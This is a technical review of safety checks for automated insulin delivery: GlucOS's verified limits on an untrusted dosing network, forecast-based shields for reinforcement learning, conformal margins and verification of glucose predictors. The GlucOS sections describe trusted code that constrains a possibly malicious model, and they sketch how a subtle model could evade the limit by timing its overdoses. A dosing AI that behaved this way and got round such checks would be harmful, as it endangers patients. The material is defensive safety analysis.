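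The signs in this formula appear to be wrong. Suppose the person from the last example receives 0.5 units during the window, and their insulin on board falls from 3 units to 2.5. One unit has then acted. Half of it offsets the glucose the body produced, and the other half lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL. The printed formula instead gives a rise of 40 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 60 mg/dL. A simple insulin balance would be S × (B·Δt + ΔIOB − ΣI), which gives the correct change of −20 mg/dL. The printed formula would still be wrong if a positive result meant a drop, because the basal term would then have the wrong sign.

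The condition that the software is meant to check follows from this formula:

S ≤ (0.9 × later reading − 1.1 × earlier reading + 30) ÷ (B·Δt − 0.99·ΔIOB + 0.01·ΣI)

The factor of 0.01 in the last term looks like a misprint for 1.01, since the previous formula counts the delivered insulin in full. These may all be slips in the write-up, and the code may be correct, but an engineer who wanted to reuse the check would have to derive it again.

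The top line of the condition is stricter than a threshold of 30 mg/dL suggests. If both readings are 150, it comes to 135 − 165 + 30 = 0, because the allowance for sensor error cancels the whole threshold. If both are 180, it comes to −6. Even with the insulin terms corrected, the check would fail for a person whose glucose was steady at 180, exactly as calculated, and would stop insulin for someone who probably needed more.

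The paper describes the proof in two opposite ways, and this example helps to settle what it could establish. In one passage, Dafny, the verification language, had to prove the biological invariant from the check. This direction makes sense for safety, because a passed check would then mean that true glucose had not fallen over 30 mg/dL further than calculated, although some failed checks would be false alarms. In another passage, a failed check implies that the invariant is broken, which can't be right, since at a steady 180 the check fails and the invariant holds.

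### How accurate the sensor has to be

The proof assumes that every glucose reading is within 10% of the true value and every pump record within 1%. Venugopalan and colleagues represent the true values with ghost variables, which exist only in the proof. They state the two error limits as preconditions, so the theorem does not apply if a reading is 12% off.

The GlucOS paper cites accuracy studies of the devices in support of these limits. Such studies usually report a glucose monitor's average error, which does not establish a limit on every reading. A sensor with an average error of 8% could easily have a large share of its readings more than 10% off. With 288 readings a day, even 1% outside the limit would mean about three a day that the proof does not cover.

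Larger errors can hide a dangerous fall. Suppose true glucose drops from 150 to 105 mg/dL when the software expects no change, which breaks the invariant by 15 mg/dL. If the sensor shows 125 and then 126, errors of about 17% and 20%, glucose seems steady. The top line of the condition is 113.4 − 137.5 + 30 = 5.9, which is positive, so the check passes. With errors of 10% in the same directions, the readings would be 135 and 115.5, the top line would be about −15, and the check would catch the fall.

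A sensor that reads consistently high would affect this check less, because much of the error cancels when the software subtracts one reading from the other. It would affect the reactive controller more, because that controller doses according to the glucose level itself. If true glucose is 140 mg/dL and the sensor shows 160, the controller corrects for 20 mg/dL that isn't there.

The pump's 1% limit covers only the insulin it dispenses, not whether that insulin leaks at the insertion site or is absorbed slowly by inflamed skin. The biological invariant can detect some differences between the insulin dispensed and the insulin absorbed, but only when glucose falls too far, and poor absorption makes glucose rise.

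### What the researchers proved

Venugopalan and colleagues proved 31 invariants across eight functions that calculate, record and limit insulin doses. They used Dafny, which checks preconditions and postconditions in the style of Hoare logic. The properties include:

- GlucOS gives a small automatic bolus only if at least 4.2 minutes have passed since the last one and glucose is at least 20 mg/dL above target.
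- The basal rate is never negative or above the user's maximum, and it is zero if current or predicted glucose is at or below the shut-off threshold.
- Insulin on board includes insulin from basal doses as well as boluses.
- The difference between the two controllers' doses stays within limits that account for the network's extra insulin over the past three hours.

These properties mostly concern arithmetic and record-keeping, which are essential. If the software failed to count basal insulin, for example, the reactive controller would overestimate how much more insulin the person needed, and the limit would rise with that estimate.

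The work exposed nine bugs. Seven involved commands with invalid parameters. A user could request a negative dose, or set a basal dose that ended before it began. A basal dose with the same start and end time could cause a division by zero. The other two were gaps in error handling. The researchers had expected most of the bugs to be in the core algorithms but found none there.

Writing preconditions often has this benefit. Anyone who specifies that the maximum dose must be at least zero has to ask what stops a user from entering −1. The programmers had presumably concentrated on the difficult parts of GlucOS and given less thought to its settings screens.

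Each function's proof also assumes that its inputs are valid, but most of the code that supplies them is unverified. The proof for the limit on the network assumes that the limit's thresholds suit the user, which a doctor or the user has to judge.

### The gap between the proof and the app

Venugopalan and colleagues verified a Dafny version of the functions, not the Swift program itself. They translated the functions by hand because no automatic translator exists between Swift and Dafny. They worked line by line, kept the same names for functions and variables, and wrote unit tests in both languages. When Dafny exposed a bug, they changed the Swift code to match the corrected Dafny version.

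In the June 2024 version of the paper, Venugopalan and colleagues say they worked in the opposite order, verifying a function in Dafny and then porting it to Swift. Either way, the claim about the app depends on the two programs behaving identically, and the evidence for that is careful reading and tests. A one-line slip, such as writing "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", could make the app wrong even though the proof still holds.

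Dafny and Swift may also treat numbers differently. Dafny's standard real numbers are exact, so if the translation uses them, its proofs don't cover Swift's rounding errors or "not a number" values. Developers also have to update the translation when the app changes, and the app grew from about 4,000 lines to 5,100 between the two versions of the paper. Proofs about compiled code, such as the machine-written ones for open-source libraries, avoid this problem because they concern the program that runs.

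All 5,100 lines of the BioKernel, the app at the centre of GlucOS, are trusted code, but the proofs cover only eight functions. A fault elsewhere in the app could still cause a wrong dose, for example by passing an old glucose reading to a verified function. The BioKernel is still small for software of this kind. Venugopalan and colleagues counted 39,800 lines in Loop, another open-source insulin delivery app, excluding a library that both apps use.

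GlucOS also has to stop a malicious model from tampering with the code that limits it. The usual way is to run the model as a separate process, but iPhone apps can't start their own processes. According to the June 2024 paper, GlucOS instead relies on Swift's type system, which controls what one part of a program can access in another. The type system is a reasonable barrier against accidents but a weaker one against an attacker, because a single flaw in it would expose the trusted code.

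The researchers first put the low-glucose alerts in a separate app that received its data through a cloud server. One participant lost the internet connection on a canoeing trip and got no alerts. The researchers then moved the alerts into the BioKernel, the trusted code, although this broke their rule of keeping it minimal. They used a simple prediction method to limit the added complexity.

### Checking what reaches the pump

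A correct dose can still do harm if the pump receives the command twice. In an example from Venugopalan and colleagues, the user asks for 3 units and a faulty pump driver sends the command again, so the pump delivers 6. The driver, which translates commands into messages for the pump, has about 14,500 lines of code, nearly three times as many as the BioKernel.

GlucOS treats the driver as untrusted. The BioKernel registers each command with a small checker between the driver and the pump, and the checker compares the driver's messages with those commands. If the driver adds, changes or drops a command, the checker rejects all further commands and GlucOS switches to manual dosing. If the dropped command was meant to cancel a delivery, the checker first sends the cancellation itself, because the pump could otherwise keep delivering insulin that the user had tried to stop.

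To test this, the researchers attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to tamper with insulin commands. The checker caught every manipulation. With an unaltered driver, a week of one person's logs contained no false alarms. The software that reads the glucose monitor has no such protection because it is part of the trusted code, and Venugopalan and colleagues leave its verification to future work.

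### Twenty-one simulated patients

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limit on 21 virtual adults, adolescents and children, using a simulator that they describe as FDA-approved. They compared time in range under the reactive controller alone, the network alone, and the network with the limit:

| Controller | Adults | Adolescents | Children | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive controller | 88.25% | 81.98% | 77.31% | 82.48% |
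| Network without limit | 93.49% | 85.23% | 86.60% | 88.44% |
| Network with limit | 92.88% | 82.38% | 85.42% | 86.84% |

The limit preserved about three quarters of the network's overall advantage. The adolescents kept only 0.4 of a possible 3.25 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain why, but their meals may have needed more early insulin than the allowance permitted.

The test conditions favoured both controllers. In the June 2024 paper, the researchers trained a separate network for each virtual patient and also tuned the reactive controller to each one. The simulator also doesn't change a patient's insulin sensitivity during a run.

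The researchers then made the network dose ten times too much insulin. Without the limit, average time in range fell from 88.44% to 0% because the virtual patients' glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL, which would have killed real people. With the limit, it was 78.22%, above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends.

Time in range doesn't distinguish low glucose from high, and neither version of the paper gives the time below 70 mg/dL for this test. The virtual patients were out of range 21.78% of the time, or over five hours a day. If low glucose made up more than about a fifth of that, they would have exceeded the recommended maximum of 4% of time below 70 mg/dL, which seems quite possible under a model that always recommended too much insulin. The limit prevented a catastrophe in the simulator, but the published figures don't show that it kept hypoglycaemia to an acceptable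 level.

In the opposite attack, the network gave a tenth of the right dose. Venugopalan and colleagues report that time in range fell to 23.32% without the limit and to 73.89% with it.

The GlucOS paper tests only extreme attacks and acknowledges that subtler ones are possible. A model that always doses ten times too much uses up its allowance almost immediately, whether or not the person is especially vulnerable at that moment. A subtler one could dose correctly until the person was already likely to have low glucose, for example after an afternoon of sport, and then deliver its full allowance of 3 units at bedtime.

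In the June 2024 paper, the researchers also tested the biological invariant in simulation. Because the simulator couldn't change a patient's insulin sensitivity, they changed the software's estimate of it. Average time in range was 57.56% without the invariant and 80.54% with it. But whenever the invariant stopped automated dosing, the simulated user dosed manually with the correct sensitivity, because the researchers assumed that users would know their own. A person whose sensitivity had just changed because of exercise often wouldn't know the new value. In the October 2025 version, the researchers leave this test out and say that existing simulators don't support changes in physiology.

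### Seven people, one of them on automated dosing

Seven people with type 1 diabetes used GlucOS in daily life. Six used only the predictive alerts, and the seventh, whom the researchers call Bob, used the full system. Sam King, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, says he is Bob in UC Davis Health's *With AI, a new 'metabolic watchdog'* (2025). The university's ethics board classed his use as "self evaluation" and exempted it from review.

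King began automated dosing in November 2023 with the reactive controller alone. At the end of January 2024, he switched to the network with the limit. Venugopalan and colleagues report one week of data for the network:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Reactive, 67 days | Reactive, last week | Network with limit, 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| 54 to 69 | 0.59% | 0.48% | 0% |
| 70 to 180 | 96.35% | 91.90% | 97.22% |
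| 181 to 250 | 2.79% | 7.62% | 2.78% |
| Above 250 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |

In a 2024 conference poster, Venugopalan and colleagues compared the network's week only with the reactive controller's last week, which makes the improvement look like more than five percentage points. Compared with the reactive controller's average over the full 67 days, the improvement is 0.87 points, or about 12 minutes a day. The last reactive week was 4.45 points below that average, so ordinary variation between weeks could easily account for a 0.87-point difference. The researchers called this a correlation study in 2024, and King, who helped design the system, knew which controller he was using.

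His HbA1c was 5.8%, close to the level of people without diabetes, but one week with the network can't have contributed much to that. The paper gives no HbA1c from before he started using GlucOS, and his time in range was already over 96% with the reactive controller. Few people with diabetes have control that good, so his week with the network is also weak evidence of how it would perform for someone who struggles to control their glucose.

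The two controllers issued the same command 33.0% of the time that week. GlucOS followed the network 39.9% of the time and the reactive controller the remaining 27.1%. Venugopalan and colleagues consider this a suitable balance. These figures show that the limit often affected real dosing, but not how many of the overruled proposals would have caused harm. By July 2025, King had replaced the network with a rule-based model similar to the one in OpenAPS. The architecture allows any such change, and the proof about the limit still applies, but the published evidence on learned dosing in GlucOS is therefore limited to one person over one week.

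In 90 days of King's data from the summer of 2024, the biological invariant failed about 1,600 times, or 9.0% of the time, roughly two hours a day. The longest run of failures lasted 65 minutes, so GlucOS never reached the two-hour limit that would have switched it to manual dosing. When Venugopalan and colleagues reviewed one week by hand, they attributed all five failures to exercise. They were presumably counting longer episodes, since 1,600 failures in 90 days is over 100 a week. The check is supposed to detect exercise, but reviewing five episodes doesn't show how many of the others were false alarms caused by the allowance for sensor error.

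The six students used the alerts for two months alongside the ordinary alarms on their glucose monitors. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and every student's time fell. If the alerts had no effect and each student were equally likely to go up or down, all six would improve about one time in 64. But there was no control group, and people may manage their diabetes more carefully during a study with weekly surveys. King told UC Davis Health that an early warning gave one student, who works in protective equipment in a laboratory, time to finish an experiment before he dealt with his glucose.

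This result supports the alerts but doesn't test the limit or the network, because the students dosed their own insulin. A deployment this small can expose practical faults, such as the alerts that failed on the canoeing trip, but it can't measure the risk of rare, severe events. Even if one person used the system for two years without a serious episode of low glucose, the true rate could still be one a year. King and his co-author Stephanie Crossen, a diabetes specialist, told UC Davis Health that they hope to build a fully automated system, which would need several trials and FDA approval.

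## Safety filters under changed conditions in a 2026 diabetes simulation

Software that forecasts glucose could be more flexible than GlucOS, rejecting only the doses that would take a particular person's glucose too low. But people respond to insulin very differently, so a forecast that suits one person may be badly wrong for another. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used one learned model to recommend doses and a second to forecast their effects and filter out unsafe doses. They tested the two models together on virtual patients that the first had not been trained on.

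### A safety constraint that holds on average

Reinforcement learning, which Neural Simplex uses for retraining, adjusts a policy (the rule by which software chooses actions) to increase its total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost for dangerous states. The algorithm then looks for a policy that solves this problem:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

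The developer chooses the limit d. Because the constraint applies to an average over many simulated episodes, a policy can satisfy it and still do badly in some of them.

The limit can also be loose. In Kwon and colleagues' formula, a steady glucose of 60 mg/dL adds 0.525 to the total every five minutes, and they set the limit, d, to 100. If that limit applies to one simulated day, the length of a training episode, a virtual patient could spend almost 16 hours at 60 mg/dL without exceeding it.

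A policy that meets the constraint on one patient may violate it on another. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the policy learns to give 2 units when glucose is 190, which lowers it to 110. If one unit lowers a new patient's glucose by 65, the same dose lowers that patient's glucose to 60. Researchers call such a change between training and use distribution shift.

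### Nine new patients for each policy

The simulator builds on the Dalla Man model that Chen and colleagues used, adding exercise, daily rhythms and sensor noise. Its virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with a pump, or type 2 with or without one. In type 2, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Basal insulin is fixed, and every five minutes the software recommends a bolus, a meal, both or neither.

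Kwon and colleagues compared eight published algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. For each age group and type of diabetes, they trained a policy on one virtual patient and then ran it for a week on the other nine.

Seven of the eight algorithms achieved a time in range of 83% to 89% on the training patients but 74% to 78% on the new patients. The eighth, PCPO, trained poorly and achieved 37% even on the training patients.

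Kwon and colleagues trained on only one patient because real patient data are scarce. A developer with more data would train on many, which should narrow the gap, but the experiment can't show by how much. It does show that satisfying the constraint in training is poor evidence of safety for other patients.

### How the shield filters a dose

The filter, called a shield, needs a model of the patient, so Kwon and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated glucose records. The network learns several basic patterns of glucose change. For each person, it calculates the weighted mixture of these patterns that best fits their recent data, without retraining.

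The shield then works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it pushes the policy towards 15 g of rescue carbohydrate and away from insulin. This step doesn't use the forecast.
2. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the bolus sizes that the policy rates most highly and pairs each with every available meal size.
3. The learned patient model forecasts a glucose path for each pair, up to two hours ahead.
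4. The shield penalises a pair if the lowest point of its path is below 80 or the highest is above an upper threshold. These thresholds are stricter than the clinical limits of 70 and 180.
5. If it finds no problem, it leaves the policy's choice alone.

The researchers switch the forecast check off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors in that range made the shield recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. A separate rule discourages all but the two smallest bolus options when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

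For a simplified example, suppose glucose is 142 mg/dL and 1 unit of insulin is still active from a dose two hours ago. One unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. The active unit will therefore lower glucose by 40 in the next two hours, and each new unit will lower it by another 20 in that time. The policy is considering three doses, none of them with a meal:

| Candidate dose | Forecast low | Shield's response | Actual low if the forecast is 10 too high | Actual low if it is 20 too high |
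|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | No penalty | 92 | 82 |
| 1 unit | 82 | No penalty | 72 | 62 |
| 2 units | 62 | Penalty | 52 | 42 |

The shield's threshold of 80 mg/dL is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70, so glucose can be overestimated by up to 10 mg/dL without falling below that limit. If the overestimate is 20 mg/dL, the shield can allow a dose that causes hypoglycaemia.

The margin doesn't cover what happens after the forecast ends. Half of the new unit acts in the third and fourth hours, so the 1-unit dose would lower this person's glucose to 62 mg/dL even if the forecast were exact. A test of the recoverable region that counted all the active insulin would have rejected the dose. The shield checks again every five minutes and would soon predict the low, but by then it could only recommend food, which doesn't help someone who is asleep.

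A penalty makes an action less likely but doesn't rule it out. The software adds −5, −10 or −15 to the logarithm of the action's probability, then rescales the probabilities. Suppose the policy gives the 2-unit dose a 70% chance and the other two doses 10% and 20%. A penalty of −5 cuts the 2-unit dose's chance to about 1.5%, so software that picks doses at random according to these probabilities would still choose it occasionally.

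The published rule seems to have a worse problem at high glucose, when corrections are most common. It would fail to separate a sensible correction from an overdose. At 200 mg/dL, no dose can bring glucose below the upper threshold of 180 within a few minutes, so every forecast path exceeds the threshold. All the candidate doses then get the same penalty, which leaves their relative chances of being chosen unchanged. The code may avoid this, for example by adding a second penalty for a forecast low, but the paper doesn't describe one.

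### The theorem and its missing number

Kwon and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. They prove that if the shield's lower threshold is 70 + ε, a dose it permits keeps glucose at or above 70 throughout that period, also with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof takes a few lines. A permitted dose has a forecast low of at least 70 + ε, and subtracting an error of at most ε leaves at least 70. The proof relies on this error bound for the learned model, which nobody has proved, and the paper gives no value for α. The shield has therefore been tested, but its safety has not been proved.

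The researchers set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the forecast's root-mean-square error of 4.4 mg/dL in their main evaluation. The average absolute error in that evaluation was 2.8 mg/dL. In an appendix, they report the average error for nine groups of patients. It exceeds the margin in five of them and reaches 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes. Some of those errors will be underestimates, which do no harm here, but a margin of 10 mg/dL isn't enough for these children. The researchers don't reconcile the two sets of figures. Fitting the mixture of patterns to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

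### Results with and without the shield

Kwon and colleagues also built a simpler shield from fixed rules. It forces rescue carbohydrate below 70 mg/dL, blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a correction above 250 if less than 2 units are active. These are the results for type 1 diabetes, averaged here over all eight algorithms:

| | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
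|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 73.3% | 11.4% | 6.8% |
| Fixed rules | 70.5% | 2.9% | 15.4% |
| Forecasting shield | 77.9% | 7.1% | 6.2% |

The paper doesn't define the denominator of its event percentages, so they aren't directly comparable with the American Diabetes Association's limits on time below 70 mg/dL.

The forecasting shield improved time in range and reduced low glucose without causing more high glucose. Kwon and colleagues conclude that it outperforms the fixed rules. But the fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events in 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, including every algorithm in type 1 diabetes. Low glucose is the more immediate danger, so it is odd to call the forecasting shield safer without qualification. The fixed rules are also a rather crude baseline, because their forced corrections and forced meals can make glucose swing up and down. A fairer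 baseline would only block insulin as glucose fell.

The abstract reports time-in-range gains of 13% to 14% for two strong algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPO, but those figures are for type 2 diabetes with a pump. In type 1, the same algorithms gained about 8 and 5 percentage points. The shield barely changed PCPO's results, since it can only reweight the actions the policy proposes. Simplex doesn't have this weakness, because its baseline controller can take over even when all of the policy's proposals are wrong.

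The test was easier than real life because the software knew when the next scheduled meal was due and how large it would be, and the virtual patients followed every recommendation that the simulator allowed. In a further test with PPO-Lag, time in range under the shield fell from 84.4% to 80.7% when patients accepted only half the recommendations, though the shield still added about 5 percentage points. For that test, the researchers reported whichever penalty strength gave the best time in range, which makes the result look better. They acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

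The forecasts also made the simulations take 33 to 41 times as long. With five minutes between decisions, that may be acceptable.

### An average guarantee and a guarantee for each patient

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, could supply the missing α. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) applies it to liver disease and describes the usual version, which works with any predictor. Researchers train the predictor on one part of the data, measure its errors on another part, and use those errors to set the width of the prediction range.

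To set the margin ε for a glucose shield, developers could take 999 two-hour forecasts from data the model hadn't trained on and record the largest overestimate in each. They would sort these from smallest to largest and use the 950th as ε. The next forecast would then have at least a 95% probability of overestimating glucose by no more than ε. If the 950th overestimate were 35 mg/dL, the shield would need a threshold of 105 mg/dL instead of 80.

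A shield needs a guarantee for the whole path because a single bad moment can cause harm. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) constructs ranges with this kind of guarantee for measurements that change over time, including the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. Three of its five prediction methods missed their target coverage before this calibration and met it afterwards.

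The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that swapping it with any of them wouldn't change the probabilities. This assumption fails if the earlier forecasts came from adults and the new patient is a child. Kwon and colleagues point out that some shields for robots already use conformal prediction, but that these shields' guarantees often don't hold when conditions change.

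Even when the assumption holds, 95% is an average over patients. If the forecast is within the margin 99% of the time for 90 patients and 59% of the time for the other ten, the average is still 95%, but the forecast fails about two times in five for those ten. They may well be the patients with the most unusual response to insulin, who need the protection most.

Calibrating each group separately helps. The liver study cites earlier work on skin images that kept its guarantee across demographic groups this way. With a separate margin for children, adult data would no longer outweigh theirs, but the margin would still reflect an average over children. Researchers could instead calibrate on one person's records, but they would need enough data from that person, and the result could stop applying when the person fell ill or took up running.

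The shield itself creates another version of this problem, because overestimating glucose makes a dose look safer than it is, so the shield is more likely to permit it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasts overestimate glucose by more than the margin, and the shield permits only 200 of the 1,000 doses. If all 50 bad forecasts are among those 200, a quarter of the permitted doses have an unreliable forecast, although the model is reliable 95% of the time overall. The theorem therefore requires 95% reliability among the doses the shield permits. Reporting errors separately for different situations is a start, and *From Prediction to Practice* (2026), a comparison of glucose forecasters, does this for the period after a bolus.

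### A proof that covers a family of models

Another approach is to prove safety for many possible models in advance and work out during operation which of them apply. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains this using the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on the track.

A train at 20 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 20² ÷ (2 × 1) = 200 m to stop. If the brakes are only guaranteed to achieve at least 0.5 m/s², the shield has to reserve 400 m. If measurements then show that they achieve at least 0.8 m/s², the shield can reduce the distance to 250 m and let the train go faster for longer.

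The original proof treats the braking strength as an unknown and establishes that the train stops in time for any true lower bound, so the engineer doesn't need a new proof for each new bound. The engineer also has to prove that a better bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Feng and colleagues use a logic designed for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and a proof assistant checks the argument.

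The remaining uncertainty is statistical, because measurements are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ, and the engineer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong bound, the bound from a single measurement needs an allowance of about 4.75σ. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces the allowance to about 0.95σ.

Each new bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineer will accept. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its existing bounds. The software chooses which measurements to combine without access to their values, so it can't keep only the favourable ones. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the system stays safe for as long as it runs, with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. The diabetes theorem covers only one decision and the length of one forecast.

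The guarantee requires the real system to match some member of the family, the noise to have the stated distribution and the system to start in a safe state. Two of the four case studies concern trains, one a robot crossing a river and one an aircraft avoiding a collision; none is medical. The shielded software never reached an unsafe state in simulation, but unshielded software crashed an average of 987 times while learning the aircraft task. On one train task, the adaptive shield scored 9.1, compared with 5.8 for a shield with fixed bounds and 10.0 for no shield. Of the 32 statements to prove, 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

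An insulin shield could treat insulin sensitivity as the unknown. It might begin with the cautious limit from the Simplex example, 0.67 units of active insulin at a glucose of 110 mg/dL, which assumes that each unit could lower glucose by up to 60 mg/dL. If measurements later reduced that maximum fall to 45 mg/dL, the shield could permit 0.89 units. But a maximum learned over a quiet week would no longer hold after an afternoon of football. The method can handle unknowns that vary, such as the slope of a railway line, if the engineer can state how quickly they vary. For insulin sensitivity, somebody would have to establish the maximum rate of change from patient data.

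The assumption of independent noise also fails for glucose sensors. In the simulator that Kwon and colleagues built, a sensor can drift until it reads up to 10% too high or too low. Averaging 25 readings from a sensor that reads 10% too high still gives a result 10% too high.

### When the sensor fails

Faulty readings affect the controller as well as the shield. Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026), in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested RL4BG, a well-known reinforcement learning controller for insulin, against a severe sensor failure and a subtle, longer-lasting distortion. Either could come from an ordinary fault or an attack. The researchers found the controller vulnerable to abnormal readings and recommend training such controllers on deliberately corrupted data.

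That training might make the controller more robust, but a shield that relies on the same sensor would still base its forecasts on the wrong readings. In the example with three doses, suppose the sensor shows 142 mg/dL when the true value is 100. The shield forecasts a low of 82 for the 1-unit dose and permits it, and the person's glucose falls to 40. No plausible margin would cover this 42 mg/dL error, because a threshold of 112 would have ruled out even giving no insulin. The device would need a way to detect the fault without relying on the sensor, such as an occasional fingerstick test.

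## Proving properties of glucose-prediction networks

The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested depends on a neural network's glucose forecasts, and its safety theorem assumes a limit on the forecast error that nobody has proved. Proving that limit would require an exact description of how the patient's glucose will behave, and no such description exists. But engineers can prove other properties of a network from its weights alone.

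Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, chose a property that any glucose predictor should have. If everything else stays the same, more insulin should never raise the predicted glucose. A function with this property is called monotonically decreasing in insulin.

A network that predicts higher glucose when given more insulin can be dangerous even if its predictions are usually good. Suppose a controller uses the network to forecast the effect of several doses and picks the one whose forecast is closest to target. If glucose is 60 mg/dL and the network predicts 65 with no insulin and 100 with 1 unit, the controller would give insulin to someone who is already hypoglycaemic.

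As Cai and colleagues warned, a network can mistakenly learn from real data that insulin raises glucose, because people take large doses of insulin with meals. The pump records every dose, but meal records are often unreliable or missing, so the network may attribute the rise in glucose caused by a meal to the insulin.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The networks in this study consist of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Here is a toy network with two neurons, where u is the insulin dose, from 0 to 4 units, and f(u) is the predicted change in glucose on some arbitrary scale:

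f(u) = −2·ReLU(u − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(u)

A tester who tried 0, 2 and 4 units would get predictions of 0, −1 and −4. The prediction falls each time, so the network seems to obey the rule.

A verification tool could instead bound the slope, the change in output per extra unit of insulin. The slope of a ReLU is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, so the first neuron contributes between −2 and 0. The second contributes 0.5 because u is never negative, which keeps the neuron on for the whole range. The total is therefore between −1.5 and 0.5. These bounds neither prove the rule, which would require an upper bound of zero or less, nor refute it, which would require a lower bound above zero.

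The tool can then split the range at u = 1, where the first neuron switches on. Above 1, both neurons are on and the slope is exactly −1.5, which proves the rule for every dose from 1 to 4 units. Below 1, only the second neuron is on and the slope is 0.5, which is a real violation of the rule. The network outputs 0.25 for half a unit and 0.5 for a whole unit, so the extra insulin raises the prediction.

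An inconclusive bound can also be a false alarm. Suppose the second term were 0.5·ReLU(u − 1). Both neurons would then switch on at 1, so the slope would be 0 below 1 and −1.5 above it, and the rule would hold. But a tool that bounds each neuron separately adds "−2 to 0" to "0 to 0.5" and gets −2 to 0.5. A slope of 0.5 would require the second neuron to be on while the first is off, which can't happen in this network. Splitting at 1 removes the false alarm.

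These bounds are too wide in places, but they are sound because they include every slope the network has. A sound tool may fail to prove a true property, but it never proves a false one. Checking only three doses, as the tester did, doesn't give this guarantee. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement for any formal method.

Splitting on a neuron that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 10 such neurons give 1,024 cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid checking most of these cases individually. A neuron that is always on or always off across the input range doesn't need a split, and rough bounds often settle many cases at once. The number of cases left to check therefore depends on the width of the input range as well as the size of the network.

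Exact solvers organise the same search as an optimisation problem. In mixed-integer linear programming, each uncertain neuron gets a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For the toy network's first neuron, the input x = u − 1 lies between −1 and 3, and these conditions describe the output y exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ 3b,  y ≤ x + 1 − b

If b is 0, the constraints force y to be 0, and if b is 1, they force y to equal x. The solver looks for the inputs that break the rule by the most. It either finds some, which anyone can check by running the network on them, or proves that there are none. In the worst case, it has to consider every combination of zeros and ones.

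### Two copies of the same network

Kushner and colleagues trained their networks on glucose and pump records from a clinical trial. The participants had type 1 diabetes, were 11 to 57 years old and contributed an average of 38 days of data. The paper reports 24 participants in one place and 29 in another. Each network takes seven glucose readings and seven insulin values from the past half-hour and predicts glucose an hour ahead.

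The researchers compared three designs. M1, the basic network, has two layers of eight neurons, which was typical of published glucose predictors. M2 processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer and combines them in the second, much as a physiological model first calculates insulin on board. M3 has the same layout as M2, with extra constraints on its weights.

To check the rule, the researchers compared two copies of a network. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that one insulin value is up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. The solver finds the largest possible value of the second prediction minus the first. If this is zero or less, the rule holds for that insulin value. The researchers repeated the check for each of the seven insulin values.

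The solver has to account for the inputs that the two copies share. The toy network's output always lies between −4 and 0.5, so a tool that bounded each copy separately would only show that their outputs differ by at most 4.5. The true maximum difference for an extra 0.1 units is 0.05.

Kushner and colleagues limited the search to fairly plausible inputs. Glucose had to be between 40 and 400 mg/dL and change by at most 25 mg/dL in five minutes. The insulin value under test could be up to 5 units, but the other six could be no more than 0.1, the level of ordinary basal insulin. The check therefore doesn't cover someone who takes two boluses within half an hour.

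M1 and M2 both violated the rule. In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised predicted glucose by almost 25 mg/dL. For M2, this corresponds to about 250 mg/dL per unit. In a real patient, one unit might lower glucose by 20 to 40 mg/dL, so M2's predicted effect had the wrong sign and was at least six times too large.

The first counterexample they printed was unrealistic, with glucose going from 176 to 151, back to 176 and then down to 77 within half an hour. So they repeated the search with 10,800 glucose sequences from the trial data, varying only the insulin. The worst violations were nearly as large as before.

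In one of these sequences, glucose fell from 81 mg/dL to 43. When the researchers raised a single insulin value from 0.21 to 0.31 units, M2's prediction for an hour later rose from 181 to 208 mg/dL. They consider this case realistic because the readings are real. However, glucose fell from 72 to 43 in the last five minutes, which exceeds the limit of 25 they had set in the first search, so the final reading could be a sensor fault. A controller would still receive that reading, and M2 would predict high glucose for a person at 43 mg/dL, and even higher glucose with more insulin.

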